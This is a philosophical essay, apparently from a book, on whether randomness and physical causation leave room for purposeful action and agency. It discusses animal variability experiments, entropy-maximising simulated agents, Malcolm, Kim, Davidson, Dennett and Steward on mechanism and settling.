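Other experiments have rewarded variety directly. In 1985, Page and Neuringer gave pigeons food when they pecked two keys in an eight-peck sequence that differed from each of their last n sequences. The number of different sequences the pigeons produced increased as n rose from 5 to 25, then fell slightly when n reached 50. Remembering fifty sequences would be very hard for a pigeon, but one that pecked at random wouldn't need to. There are 256 possible sequences, so a random one has about an 82 per cent chance of differing from all of the last fifty.

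Neuringer and Jensen conclude that reward can control how variable behaviour is, just as it can control how hard a rat presses a lever. They think this explains how voluntary action can seem both purposeful and unpredictable. A tennis player usually hits the ball where the opponent can't reach it, and an observer can often predict that shot. But sometimes the player does better with a shot that nobody expects, as long as it lands in the court.

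They also asked people to watch simulated actors make choices and judge how voluntary the choices looked. The choices looked most like voluntary human ones when the actors divided them between the options in proportion to the rewards, and when they became more repetitive or more random as the rewards required. These judgements show what people look for in a voluntary action, but they don't show that the actors were agents, since the actors were only programs written to produce these patterns.

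Nergaard and Holth (2020), in *A Critical Review of the Support for Variability as an Operant Dimension*, accept that animals vary their behaviour more when variety is rewarded, but doubt that reward acts on variety as such. They point out that some conditions affect variety in unexpected ways. For example, separating an action from its reward usually makes learning harder, but in one experiment it made pigeons' behaviour more varied. The pigeons had to make sequences of four pecks that differed from their previous two sequences. When they could peck freely, fewer than 32 per cent of their sequences qualified. When the experimenter imposed a two-second pause after each peck, about 75 per cent did, not far below the 88 per cent that random pecking would achieve.

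Nergaard and Holth suggest that the variety is a by-product. On their account, reward strengthens a sequence, the pigeon repeats it and gets nothing, the sequence weakens, and another takes its place. Neuringer proposes that animals have an internal source of random variation, and that remembering their last few responses interferes with it. On his view, the pauses help because they give the pigeon time to forget. He also cites the finding that alcohol disrupts repetitive behaviour but has little effect on behaviour that is already variable.

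If Nergaard and Holth are right, the pigeon results are weaker evidence that animals can be unpredictable on purpose. The rats' behaviour is harder to explain this way, because the rats facing the strongest program seem to have stopped responding to rewards.

### Not knowing where you are

Randomness can help even without an opponent. Imagine a corridor of three cells with food in the middle one. An agent is equally likely to start in either end cell, and the two look exactly alike. Because the agent has no memory, a deterministic policy must choose the same direction in both. If it always goes right, it finds the food at once from the left-hand cell but walks into the wall for ever from the right-hand one. If it always goes left, it gets stuck in the left-hand cell instead. An agent that picks a direction at random at each step will eventually reach the food from either end.

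If the agent tosses a fair coin at each step, it will almost certainly reach the food from either cell, in two steps on average. To compare the policies, suppose the food is worth 1 if the agent reaches it on the first step, 0.9 on the second, 0.81 on the third, and so on.

| Policy | Value from left cell | Value from right cell | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always go right | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Toss a coin at each step | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
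| Go right, then left if that fails | 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| See which cell it is, and go straight to the food | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The third policy needs one bit of memory, to record whether the agent has already tried going right, and the fourth needs better sensing. Satinder Singh, Tommi Jaakkola and Michael Jordan proved in 1994 that when an agent without memory can't tell some situations apart, the best random policy can be better than the best deterministic one by any margin. But randomness only partly makes up for the missing information, since both deterministic policies at the bottom of the table do better than the coin-flipping policy.

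### Flies in an empty arena

Animals also vary their behaviour when nothing around them changes. Maye, Hsieh and colleagues (2007), in *Order in Spontaneous Behavior*, glued fruit flies to small hooks and suspended each one in an evenly lit drum for 30 minutes. Thirteen flies saw only plain white. In two other groups of thirteen, each fly could steer by turning its drum, which had a single stripe for one group and an even pattern for the other. A meter recorded each fly's attempts to turn, which included sudden sharp turns like those of free flight.

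If simple noise in the brain caused these turns, their timing should have resembled the clicks of a Geiger counter near a steady source. But the flies had too many long intervals between turns. Shuffling the intervals also destroyed some of the structure in the record, so the timing of a turn depended partly on earlier ones. The researchers then built mathematical models from one part of each record and used them to predict the rest. Nonlinear models, in which small differences can grow, made better predictions than linear ones.

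Maye and colleagues concluded that the fly's brain contains an "initiator", a largely deterministic but unstable mechanism that generates turns without any outside trigger. They call the resulting behaviour indeterministic, which is correct as a description of stimulus and response, because the same white surroundings were followed by different turns. But they acknowledge that the underlying process in the brain's circuits may be fully deterministic. The experiment therefore doesn't support the hope that the brain's variability leaves more than one future possible.

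The tests ruled out several kinds of random process, but not every kind, and some noise probably also contributes. The purpose of the variability is also uncertain, since the flies had nothing to find and no way to escape. Maye and colleagues suggest that the pattern suits a search for scarce, scattered things, and that unpredictable turns help a female house fly evade a pursuing male. If so, a fly would benefit from variability that its brain can increase or reduce.

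Group averages can hide this kind of variability. In *Collective action or individual choice* (2021), Steymans, Pujol-Lereis and colleagues let fruit flies choose between a light and a dark passage, and about 70 per cent walked into the light. This could mean that seven flies in ten always choose the light, or that every fly chooses it seven times in ten. The researchers retested flies from both groups and concluded that individual preference and spontaneity both play a part.

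### Variety for its own sake

In all these cases variety serves some other end, such as food or safety. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, reverse this. Their simulated agents seek food only in order to go on behaving in varied ways. An agent of this kind chooses its policy to maximise

V(s) = E[ Σ γᵗ ( α H(A | sₜ) + β H(S′ | sₜ, aₜ) ) ],

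where H(A | sₜ) is the entropy of its action at time t and H(S′ | sₜ, aₜ) is the uncertainty about what state that action will lead to. The weights α and β set the importance of each, and γ discounts the future. The researchers call this the maximum occupancy principle. A dead agent has no options and so no entropy, which gives the agent a reason to stay alive.

Such an agent sometimes acts almost deterministically. For example, let α be 1, β be 0 and γ be 0.9, and suppose that a starving agent can go towards food or away from it. If it goes away, it dies. If it eats, it will have a free choice between two moves at every later step, which is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 bits. Under the best policy, as derived by Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues, the probability of each action is proportional to 2 raised to the power of 0.9 times the value of what follows. The odds in favour of the food are therefore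 2⁹ to 1, so the agent goes towards it about 99.8 per cent of the time. Once it has eaten, it chooses between its two moves with equal probability.

The simulations showed the same pattern. In an arena of four rooms, each with food in one corner, the maximum occupancy agent explored widely while it had energy and went almost straight to food when its energy ran low. An agent that sought only food spent most of its time near one source, even though the researchers had added enough random moves for it to survive as long as the maximum occupancy agent. An agent that moved entirely at random soon starved. In another simulation, a "mouse" had to lure a "cat" round an obstacle to reach food. The maximum occupancy mouse went clockwise and anticlockwise about equally often, while a mouse rewarded only for staying alive went clockwise up to 90 per cent of the time.

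*Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) suggests that these agents look goal-directed because they maximise variety over the long term rather than at each step. A far-sighted agent gives up some variety now to have more later. Short-sighted agents did worse in a version with a "noisy" room, where moves had random effects. If β was high enough, the uncertainty attracted them, and they spent much of their time there, unable to control where they went.

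Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, suggest that maximum occupancy agents could be said to have greater agency than reward-seekers, because their actions come from internal drives rather than rigid external goals. This reason is doubtful, since researchers wrote the objectives of both. A better reason for counting maximum occupancy agents as agents is that they vary their behaviour according to their situation. The random walker, by contrast, starved because it varied its moves as much as possible at every step.

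### Chance proposes, the agent selects

Some philosophers have tried to give randomness a similar role in human choice. In 1880, William James compared new ideas to Darwin's variations. He thought that an unstable brain produces many ideas by accident, and that experience confirms a few and refutes the rest. In 1978, Dennett described a two-stage model of decision. First, a partly undetermined process brings considerations to mind. The agent then rejects some as irrelevant, weighs the others and decides. Mele later developed a version in which chance affects only which of a person's beliefs come to mind while she deliberates, though he did not claim that people really work this way.

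The model puts chance in the generation of ideas, where it can be useful. Suppose the woman who is late for her train could think of a short cut, a taxi, a bus or a lift from a neighbour, and that any such idea has a one-in-five chance of getting her there on time. If she has five independent ideas, her chance of catching the train rises from 20 to 67 per cent, provided she can recognise one that will work. Chance may determine which ideas occur to her, but she takes the short cut because she judges it the quickest.

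A two-stage model also avoids the problem of luck in the case of Bob, who had to choose between tossing a coin on time and cheating for fifty dollars. Chance might affect whether Bob remembers that the gambler often doesn't pay, but it doesn't affect whether he acts on his final judgement.

The usual objection is that if the second stage is deterministic, only one decision can follow once the ideas have come to mind. All the indeterminism is then in the first stage, which the woman controls no more than a bacterium controls the direction it faces after a tumble. Robert Kane and others therefore thought that the model gives too little freedom. But if the second stage is also undetermined, the problem of luck returns, because two people with the same ideas and the same judgement might decide differently.

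A defender can reply that the agent has some indirect control over the first stage. If her first three ideas are bad, she can keep thinking, just as a bacterium can cut a bad run short. This makes her a better agent, but it doesn't require anything undetermined. Dennett, a compatibilist, later argued that a pseudo-random source of ideas would serve her equally well.

### Does it have to be physical chance?

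Dennett's point also applies to most of the other cases. A search needs varied directions, which a pseudo-random number generator can supply. The maximum occupancy agents presumably used one, since ordinary computer simulations do.

The corridor is slightly different, because a generator has to store its last number. An agent with that much memory could go right and then left, which is better than tossing a coin. An agent with no memory must get its randomness from somewhere else, for example from molecules that jostle it. That jostling could be deterministic too, as long as it is unrelated to which cell the agent is in.

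Concealment is the one case in which the source of randomness matters, because an opponent may be able to work out its pattern. For example, a player of matching pennies might use the toy generator that multiplies by 5, adds 3 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 16. If the player shows heads on odd numbers, the coins will strictly alternate, and any attentive opponent will win. Showing heads on numbers of 8 or more hides this pattern. But the series still repeats every 16 rounds, and an opponent who knows the rule can always find the player's place in it after five rounds and win every round from then on.

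A stronger pseudorandom generator with a secret seed would defeat any opponent who couldn't do the calculation needed to predict its output. Tervo and colleagues could not tell whether their rats used a truly random process or an approximation, and they say no experiment could prove it was truly random. Whatever the rats used, they earned rewards on about 48 per cent of trials against the strongest program, close to the 50 per cent that a fair coin would earn. Physical chance would give a further advantage only against an opponent who knew the player's exact state and could compute what followed from it.

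## If every movement has a physical cause, is there still room for purposes?

An opponent who could calculate a player's next move from her exact physical state would not need to know that she wanted to win. If people's physical states account for everything they do, it is hard to see what their purposes could add.

The worry that physical causes leave no room for purposes is at least as old as Plato. In a passage of the *Phaedo* that Williamson quotes, Socrates is in prison awaiting execution, and he imagines someone explaining why he is there by the way his bones and sinews are bent. He answers that he is there because he thinks it right to accept the penalty, and that otherwise his bones and sinews would have been in Megara or Boeotia long ago. But a complete physiology would also explain why they stayed in prison.

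### Malcolm's ladder

In *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964), Charles Taylor argued that explanation by goals and explanation by earlier causes are rivals. (He is not the Richard Taylor who criticised the 1943 essay about purpose.) On his view, a goal explains an action if the action happens because the goal requires it. If laws stated without reference to goals account for the action, the goal does not explain it.

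Malcolm (1968) developed this into a detailed argument in *The Conceivability of Mechanism*. He imagined a future science with laws of the form "whenever an organism of structure S is in neural state q, it makes movement m". These laws would cover every human movement except those caused by an outside force, without mentioning desires or intentions. He used the term "mechanism" for the view that such a theory is true.

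In his main example, the wind blows a man's hat onto a roof and the man climbs a ladder to get it back. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If mechanism is true, earlier states of the man's nervous system are sufficient for all his movements on the ladder.
2. He would therefore have moved in exactly the same way without any intention of getting his hat.
3. A cause has to make a difference: without it, the effect would not have happened.
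4. So his intention did not cause his movements, and "he climbed it to get his hat" does not explain them.
5. The same is true of everyone's movements. But it makes no sense to suppose that people have intentions that never affect what they do.
6. So if mechanism is true, nobody has intentions and nobody acts.

The fifth step relies on a point Malcolm took from Taylor. Part of what we mean by intending to do something is that we do it if nothing interferes. Suppose the man knew where the ladder was, had no fear of heights, did not expect anyone to take the ladder away and had no other reason to stay on the ground. If he still didn't climb, he did not intend to get his hat. This is true because of what the words mean, whereas we would need research to connect a neural state with a movement of the leg.

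Malcolm also inferred that neurophysiology could never be more basic than explanation by purposes. Going without food makes people hungry only because it starves their cells, so a law about fasting depends on a law about cells. A truth of meaning can't depend on a law of nature in this way. He was right about that, but it leaves neurophysiology with plenty to explain. By definition, sleeping pills tend to make people sleep, yet chemistry can explain why a particular pill works. Similarly, neurophysiology might explain how this man came to have his intention and how it moved his legs.

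Malcolm supported the second step with another example. A man turns a doorknob, and at that moment a hidden electric mechanism, unconnected to the knob, opens the door. We can't say that the man opened it. If a second mechanism turned the knob independently of his hand, he didn't turn the knob either. Malcolm thought that if neurophysiology could completely explain the movement of the man's hand, we couldn't even say that the man moved it. But the comparison assumes that the man's neural states are as unconnected to his intention as the door mechanism is to the knob, and most of Malcolm's critics deny this.

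### Asserting that mechanism is true

Malcolm went on to argue that nobody can consistently assert mechanism. To assert something is to utter a sentence intentionally. If mechanism rules out intentions, anyone who asserts it provides a counterexample to it. They also could not have rational grounds for the assertion if mechanism were true, because saying something for a reason is intentional.

Malcolm compared asserting mechanism with a man saying that he is unconscious. The man can't truly say this of himself, though someone else can say it of him. Malcolm argued that nobody can truly assert mechanism unless they exempt themselves and apply the theory only to other people.

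He did not claim that this makes mechanism false. A world inhabited only by mechanisms is possible, though on his view nobody in it could say what it was like. The paradox also depends on the earlier argument that mechanism excludes purposes. If a neural explanation of a woman's lip movements is compatible with her meaning to speak, she can assert mechanism without contradicting herself. The paradox therefore shows how much we would lose if mechanism excluded purposes, but gives no further reason to believe that it does.

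In a postscript, Malcolm admitted that he had not really proved that complete neural and purposive explanations of the same movements are incompatible. When he imagined a technician producing a stream of sounds by controlling the speaker's nerves, the sounds no longer seemed to him to be speech. He conceded that a misleading analogy might have caused this impression.

### One event, two explanations

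Kim (1989), in *Mechanism, purpose, and explanatory exclusion*, returned to the man on the ladder and defended the general principle that one event does not have two complete and independent explanations. Suppose one investigator says that faulty wiring fully explains a house fire, and another says that arson does. We would want to know how the two accounts are related. The arsonist may have damaged the wiring, or each investigator may have found only part of the cause. Occasionally two separate fires, each sufficient to burn the house down, do start at once. But it would be an extraordinary coincidence if every human action had two unrelated causes that always produced the same movement.

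The principle rules out only a second complete cause that is independent of the man's brain, so it does not by itself show that his purpose has no effect. Kim concluded that if a reason causes an action, its power to do so must depend on that of the neural event that accompanies it. He thought the puzzle would remain until someone explained how the two are related.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* states a stronger principle, that no event has more than one sufficient cause. This threatens even a purpose that depends on the brain, if the purpose is distinct from the physical state that is sufficient for the movement. *What's Wrong With Nonreductive Physicalism?* (2023) recounts how Kim used reasoning of this kind against philosophers who accept that physical causes are everywhere but hold that mental causes are irreducible.

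### Goldman: without the intention, a different brain

Alvin Goldman replied to Malcolm in *The Compatibility of Mechanism and Purpose* (1969). He argued that wants and intentions may be realised in neural states, or tied to them by laws of nature. In either case, Malcolm's second step does not follow from the first. If the man had lacked his intention, his brain would have been in a different state, and he would probably have stayed on the ground. We therefore can't find out what he would have done by imagining exactly the same brain state without the intention.

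The mistake is easier to see with a parcel that weighs 7.3 kilograms and tips a balance set at 5 kilograms. Weighing 7.3 kilograms is enough to tip the balance, but it doesn't follow that the parcel would still have tipped it if it had weighed 5 kilograms or less.

Malcolm had considered similar replies. He thought it meaningless to say that an intention might turn out to be a brain process, because nobody could discover whether the intention was located in the brain. He also considered the view that one neural state causes both the intention and the movement, but objected that the connection between them would then be accidental, so people might always do what they intended not to do.

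A follower of Goldman can use Malcolm's own point about meaning. If a brain state regularly caused people to climb ladders, that would be a good reason not to count it as the intention to stay on the ground. On this view, the meaning of "intention" limits which brain states can realise which intentions.

Williamson objects that Goldman's approach still leads to epiphenomenalism, the view that mental states are by-products with no effects of their own. This is a serious problem if only a law connects the intention to the neural state. When a barometer falls before a storm, there would probably have been no storm if it had not fallen, but the barometer does not cause the storm. The objection is weaker if the neural state realises the intention, because then the intention is not a separate by-product, just as weighing more than 5 kilograms is not a side effect of weighing 7.3 kilograms.

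### Davidson: reasons as causes

Some philosophers separated purposes from causes on other grounds, which Sayre-McCord (1989) explains in *Functional Explanations and Reasons as Causes*. They held that reasons and actions are conceptually connected, and they accepted Hume's principle that a cause and its effect must be distinct, with no such connection between them. It seems to follow that reasons can't cause actions.

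Donald Davidson argued in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963) that a reason can cause an action even if the two are conceptually connected. The conceptual connection is between our descriptions of the events, and whether one event causes another does not depend on how we describe them. For example, "the cause of the fire caused the fire" is true by virtue of its meaning, but if that cause was a dropped cigarette, the cigarette still started the fire.

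Davidson also argued that we need causes to distinguish the reason for which someone acts from other reasons they merely have. The man may want both to get his hat and to inspect his gutters, and know that climbing the ladder would let him do both. If he climbs only for the hat, something must make this true. Davidson's answer was that wanting the hat caused him to climb, and wanting to inspect the gutters did not. Internet Infidels' *Naturalism, Free Choices, and Conscious Experiences* (2007) gives a simple version of the view. Visiting a gym for the sake of your health means that the visit is caused by your wish to be healthy and your belief that the gym will help.

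Davidson later argued that each mental event that causes a movement is also a physical event. The climbing would then have one cause, which we can describe either as a want or as activity in the brain, so there would be no second cause to exclude. But critics ask whether the event causes the climbing because it is a want. When a red brick breaks a window, its redness makes no difference. If being a want is like being red in this respect, purposes still make no difference to how we move.

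A want can also cause a movement without making it purposeful. Suppose the man wants his hat so badly that he trembles, and a spasm throws him onto the first rung. His want caused the movement, but he did not climb. Saying that reasons are causes is therefore not enough to explain purposeful action. The reason must cause the movement in the right way, and Davidson admitted that he could not fully specify what that way is.

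### Dennett: breakdowns and explanations

*Mechanism and Responsibility* (Dennett, 1973) examines why physical explanations seem to displace purposive ones. Dennett imagines a man who never says the word "father". A psychoanalyst suspects unconscious hatred, and a layman suspects he is doing it for a bet. A neurosurgeon then finds a tiny lesion in the speech centre of the man's brain, and both earlier explanations fail.

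Dennett thought that cases like this mislead us because they are breakdowns. We usually look for a physical explanation of behaviour when something has gone wrong, so we associate such explanations with a lack of reasons. He distinguished three stances from which to predict what a system will do. The physical stance uses the system's actual physical state and the laws of nature. The design stance uses what the system is built to do. The intentional stance uses what would be reasonable for the system to do, given its aims and information.

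For example, we can predict that a calculator will give 108 for 18 × 6 by doing the multiplication ourselves. If someone has just dropped it, we may have to examine its parts instead. We then stop assuming that its answer will be right, but we don't assume that it will be wrong. The answer 108 is correct even if the circuits made it inevitable. In the same way, the climb can be a reasonable way to get the hat even if the man's brain made it inevitable.

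On this approach, the neural account explains how the man's legs came to move, and the purposive account explains what made climbing reasonable. Bertrand Russell drew a similar distinction in a passage quoted in *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (1990). He said that "Why?" can mean "What purpose did this serve?" or "What earlier circumstances caused it?", though he thought that only the second question had led to scientific knowledge.

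Asking about purpose can also reveal the kind of pattern Dennett's Martians would miss. Bennett points out that an animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many stimuli, and he doubts that any physiological explanation covers exactly those cases.

But as Malcolm had already pointed out, explanations of actions and of movements are relevant to each other. The man can't climb the ladder unless his body goes up it, so whatever explains his body's going up bears on why he climbed. Campbell and Moore (2009), in *On Kim's exclusion principle*, also argue that none of the standard replies of this kind entirely succeeds against Kim. *Kim on Causal Exclusion* quotes Kim as making an exception for people who regard explanations as mere fictions or instruments. Dennett could use this exception, since he judged the intentional stance by how well it predicts, but he would then have more trouble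 showing that purposes affect what happens.

Dennett's remarks on how arguments work are more helpful. A spoken argument reaches a listener's ears as sound waves and changes what happens in the brain, so someone whose movements all have physical causes can still be argued with. If a neighbour shouts that the hat has blown down into the garden, the man on the ladder will probably come down. Dennett contrasted such cases with creeping up behind someone and yelling "flinch, please!" The person flinches, but not in order to obey, since any other words yelled as loudly would have had the same effect. The man on the ladder responds to what his neighbour's words mean. If a spasm were carrying him upwards, he would keep going whatever he heard about his hat. This sensitivity to meaning helps to identify the right kind of causal path.

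### List and Menzies: what would have made a difference

Malcolm was right that a cause should make a difference, but List and Menzies (2008), in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, use this idea to reach the opposite conclusion. On their account, A causes B if B would occur if A did, and would not occur if A did not.

Suppose that the man's brain could be in any of four states, two of which realise the intention to get the hat.

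| Brain state | Intention | What he does |
|---|---|---|
| A | Get the hat | Climbs |
| B | Get the hat | Climbs |
| C | Leave the hat | Stays on the ground |
| D | Leave the hat | Stays on the ground |

He is actually in state A. Without the intention to get the hat, he would have been in C or D and stayed on the ground, so the intention makes a difference. But if he had not been in exactly state A, he might well have been in the slightly different state B and still have climbed. On this test, his intention caused the climb, but his exact neural state did not. For the same reason, it is better to say that the balance tipped because the parcel weighed more than 5 kilograms than to say that it tipped because the parcel weighed exactly 7.3 kilograms.

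List and Menzies conclude that whether a lower-level cause excludes a higher-level one depends on the facts of the case. If only state A led to climbing, and a man in state B stayed on the ground, the intention would not reliably produce the climb and the exact neural state would be the better candidate. (List has also used a separation of levels to argue that several options can be open to an agent.)

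Some philosophers reply that causes produce their effects, and that electrical activity produces the muscle contractions whether or not it passes a test about other possible cases. It also sounds odd to say that the state of the man's brain did not cause him to climb. Part of the oddness goes away if we specify which effect we mean. The intention explains why he climbed at all, while the exact neural state explains the details of how he moved. If we ask why his left foot landed two centimetres from the end of the rung and not three, for example, the difference between A and B may matter and the intention may not. Malcolm's second step treats these two questions as one, because it is about whether the man would have moved in exactly the same way.

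### Sehon: purposes that are not causes

Scott Sehon, in *Teleological Realism* (2005), defends a different kind of compatibility, arguing that explaining an action by its purpose is not causal explanation. Saying that the man climbed in order to get his hat tells us what he was directing his behaviour towards, not which earlier event produced it. We identify his purpose by asking which goal makes the best sense of what he did in his circumstances. If purposes aren't causes, they can't compete with neural causes, however complete neurophysiology becomes.

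*Mechanism and purpose* also defends teleological explanation as complete in its own right. A mechanistic explanation relies on a stable relation between a mechanism and its effect, and a teleological one on a stable relation between a goal and the means to it. If neither can replace the other without loss, Kim's principle is false, because some events have two complete explanations.

Davidson's gutters example is a difficulty for this approach. The man wanted both to get his hat and to inspect the gutters. If neither want caused him to climb, a teleological realist must explain what makes it true that he climbed for the hat. She can say that he would not have climbed if the hat had blown into the garden, even though the gutters still needed inspecting. This seems right, but a causal theorist will say that it is true because of how his wants affect his movements.

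Malcolm's technician raises the same problem. Suppose a boy wants to catch a ball, and a technician who controls his nerves makes him run after it. The running makes sense given the boy's goal, but he is not the one doing it. The realist might reply that the technician would have kept him running straight on if the ball had bounced to the left. But this reply is unavailable if the technician always makes the boy do whatever suits his goal. On a causal theory, we can at least ask whether the boy's own wants were controlling his legs in the right way. On Sehon's view, explanations by purpose do not compete with physiological ones, but the connection between purposes and movements is harder to understand.

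### Complete physics, with or without determinism

Malcolm's argument does not need determinism, although he called mechanism a special application of physical determinism and his imaginary laws left only one possible movement. Suppose instead that the laws give a man in neural state A a 0.9 probability of climbing, and that nothing else in the physical world affects whether he climbs. We could still argue that his neural state settles the probability and that his intention adds nothing.

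Dennett wrote that a mechanistic explanation seems to make a purposive one unnecessary, whether or not the mechanism includes "random" interveners. A man who can't say "father" because of a lesion has no better reason for avoiding the word if the lesion formed by chance. Williamson believes that actions have to be physically undetermined, but he also accepts that a probabilistic theory of the brain would threaten agency.

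The threat comes from the completeness of physical explanation. A physical description is complete, as far as a movement is concerned, if learning the person's intention can't improve a prediction based on the full physical state. In symbols,

P(movement | physical state, intention) = P(movement | physical state).

The two probabilities are equal whether or not physics is deterministic. They are 0 or 1 if it is deterministic, but may lie in between if it involves chance.

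Determinism could also be true without this kind of completeness. If immaterial souls moved people's bodies according to strict laws, the world as a whole would be deterministic, but nobody could predict the man's climb from his brain alone. Malcolm's argument would not apply, although an agency incompatibilist would still object that the man had only one possible future.

Even a complete physical cause for every movement doesn't show that intentions are causally irrelevant. Suppose a man's brain is equally likely to be in any of four states. In A and B he intends to climb, and the probability that he will is 0.9. In C and D he lacks that intention, and the probability is 0.1. Someone who learns whether he intends to climb can then predict much better whether he will. Someone who already knows his exact brain state can't improve the prediction by learning his intention, but someone who already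 knows his intention can't improve it by learning whether he is in A or B either. If this redundancy made the intention causally irrelevant, it would make the difference between A and B causally irrelevant too.

Chance alone does not create room for purposes. Suppose a thousand men are in the same physical state and 900 of them climb. If that state realises the same intention in all of them, the intention can't explain why these 900 climbed and the other hundred did not. If instead only the 900 intended to climb, knowing a man's intention changes the probability of his climbing from 0.9 to 1 or 0. The description of their physical state then left out something that affects this probability, so it was incomplete. An incompatibilist who wants purposes to settle what physics leaves open needs this incompleteness as well as chance, which is why Helen Steward's account includes downward causation,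 the influence of a whole animal on its own parts.

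## Does acting require that more than one future be open?

Steward (2012), in *The Metaphysical Presuppositions of Moral Responsibility*, argues that nothing could act in a deterministic world, neither people nor cats. She gives the argument at greater length in her book *A Metaphysics for Freedom*, from the same year. In outline, it runs:

1. To act is to settle, at the time of acting, whether something happens.
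2. Nothing can settle now what the past and the laws of nature have already settled.
3. In a deterministic world, the past and the laws have already settled everything that happens now.
4. Therefore, nothing acts in a deterministic world.

In *Agency and Incompatibilism*, Clarke defines "settling" as it is used here. An action settles whether something happens if, given the laws, the action guarantees one answer and nothing earlier guaranteed either answer. Suppose the woman on her way to the station turns left at a corner, which guarantees that she goes left. If determinism is true, the state of the world a century ago also guaranteed this, so on this definition her action doesn't settle whether she goes left.

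### Two-way powers

Steward connects settling with what philosophers call a two-way power, the power to do something or to refrain from it. Sugar in hot tea has only a one-way power, because it can't do anything but dissolve. Steward thinks an agent's motives and decisions are never enough to produce a movement. Someone may resolve to get up at six, have excellent reasons to do so, and still lie there. Getting up is a further step that the person has to take at the time.

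Steward requires only that the agent could have refrained under some description of what it did, such as moving its body in exactly that way. On her view, an animal can meet this requirement even when instinct drives it. She accepts that a bored cat that has just spotted a mouse may be unable to refrain from stalking it, but the cat can still take one route or another, creep faster or slower, and stop more or less often to look. Similarly, a parent whose children are trapped in a burning house may be unable to stay outside, but can go in by the front door or the back.

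This makes her view much easier to believe, since it allows the woman running for her train to have had no real alternative to running. It also makes action depend heavily on whether small details are open. Suppose the cat was bound to stalk the mouse and only the exact placing of its paws was open. If chance tremors in its muscles determined where each paw landed, the cat would not settle those details, which is the luck objection on a small scale. If the cat placed each paw to avoid the dry leaves it saw, it would seem to control its steps even if its state and surroundings allowed no others.

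### Agency rather than blame

Incompatibilists have usually argued that it would be unfair to blame people who could not have done otherwise. Harry Frankfurt challenged this with a kind of thought experiment. In Steward's version, Gunnar plans to shoot Ridley. Cosser, who also wants Ridley dead, has put a device in Gunnar's brain that would give him an irresistible desire to shoot if he wavered. Gunnar never wavers, so the device does nothing. He seems to be to blame, although he could not have avoided shooting Ridley.

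Steward replies that if the device had operated, the shooting would have been Cosser's action, if it was anyone's, so Gunnar could still have refrained from the action of shooting. The philosophers John Fischer and Derk Pereboom object to replies of this sort. They argue that an alternative matters only if it helps to explain why the person deserves blame, and that the ability to use a different door or a different arm doesn't help to explain this.

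Steward agrees that such alternatives have nothing to do with fairness. She thinks they matter because without them there would be no agent, and only an agent can be responsible for anything. Her conclusion about responsibility therefore depends on her conclusion about agency, so an animal that nobody blames, such as a cat, is as useful an example for her argument as a murderer.

### Two kinds of settling

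Clarke's main objection is that a matter can be settled in two different senses. Suppose a man reads about the Kennedy assassination, talks to people who know the evidence, and makes up his mind that Oswald acted alone. In doing so, he settles whether he believes this. If determinism is true, conditions in the distant past guaranteed that he would come to believe it. But his mind was not made up in the distant past, or even the day before. So the past can have settled the matter in one sense and he can have settled it in another, without contradiction.

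Steward anticipated part of this. She allows that when a row of dominoes falls, the third may settle whether the fourth falls, even though the fall of the first had already guaranteed that it would. But she denies that the third domino settles anything *at the time* it falls, and says that her argument depends on this. Clarke answers that when people say that someone settled a question at a certain time, they ordinarily imply nothing about indeterminism. Likewise, when he tells a graduate student that how she arranges her studies is up to her, he isn't taking a position on the laws of nature.

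Eagle makes a similar point in *AJP Book Note*. He agrees that if something else settles the outcome when he acts, it must do so through his action rather than by bypassing him. He finds no stronger requirement in his own concept of agency.

If Clarke is right, Steward's argument changes the meaning of "settle" halfway through. Agents plausibly always settle something in the weaker sense, but nobody can settle in the stronger sense what the past has already guaranteed. To reach her conclusion, Steward needs to show that acting involves the stronger sense. According to Clarke, she said at a meeting in 2014 that a later part of her book does this, but he could not identify the argument she meant.

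Steward's best evidence comes from psychology. Infants as young as three months treat some things very differently from others. She thinks that people naturally see these special things as sources of their own movement, with a point of view, wants, and a body that belongs to them. She believes that this "agency scheme" also includes the two-way power. She cites experiments by Shaun Nichols which suggest that people think an agent could have refrained from what it did, but that an inanimate object had to behave as it did in the circumstances. She admits that this evidence is limited.

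The experiments with infants are good evidence that people distinguish animals from objects very early, but much weaker evidence that the distinction involves determinism. A baby can expect a cat to move by itself without having any view about whether, given the whole past, the cat could have stayed still. Even if most adults did assume that the future was open, they might be wrong about what agency requires. Eagle compares the idea of agency to the idea of a well-adapted animal. Before Darwin, people thought a well-adapted animal must have had a designer, and they still called animals well adapted after learning that no designer was needed.

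### Does the argument beg the question?

Some critics object that Steward defines action in a way that excludes determinism. She replies that her opponents also settle the question by definition, in favour of compatibility, when they adopt the causal theory of action. This is Davidson's view that a movement is an action if beliefs and desires cause it in the right way, and it allows for determined actions because a chain of determined events can include beliefs and desires.

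She also thinks the theory is false, for three reasons. Davidson's successors have done no better than he did at saying what "the right way" is. People pace up and down, fidget and scratch their ears without any belief or desire that would explain it. And the theory is supposed to explain what agents are, but it relies on the idea of a *bodily* movement, which already implies someone whose body it is, whereas a clock moves its hands without having a body.

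These are serious criticisms of the causal theory, but a compatibilist does not have to hold that theory. Clarke points out that determinism implies nothing about what causes are. One could believe that the whole cat, rather than a set of states inside it, causes its legs to move, and also that earlier events determined that the cat would do so.

Sarah Broadie developed an alternative of this kind. Steward (2013), in *Responses*, explains it with the example of a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of the companion on his rope. His hand opens, but only because this wish makes him nervous. Like the man whose spasm threw him onto the ladder, he has not acted. Broadie says that causal theorists look for the cause in the wrong place. On her account, an animal acts whenever something present to its mind, such as food it wants or a place of safety, starts a movement and keeps it going. Her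 account makes no reference to settling and seems compatible with determinism.

Steward is "inclined to concede" that her criticisms apply to only one type of compatibilism. She raises two doubts about Broadie's alternative. First, a reason such as "he was heavy" explains why the climber *loosened his grip*, which is already an action, so Broadie has not explained action in terms of anything simpler. Second, people often have no goal when they lick their lips or cross their legs. Both doubts concern whether anyone can define action in other terms, and neither shows that an action could not be determined. They therefore do not count against a compatibilist who thinks that action is indefinable.

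### Physics from the armchair

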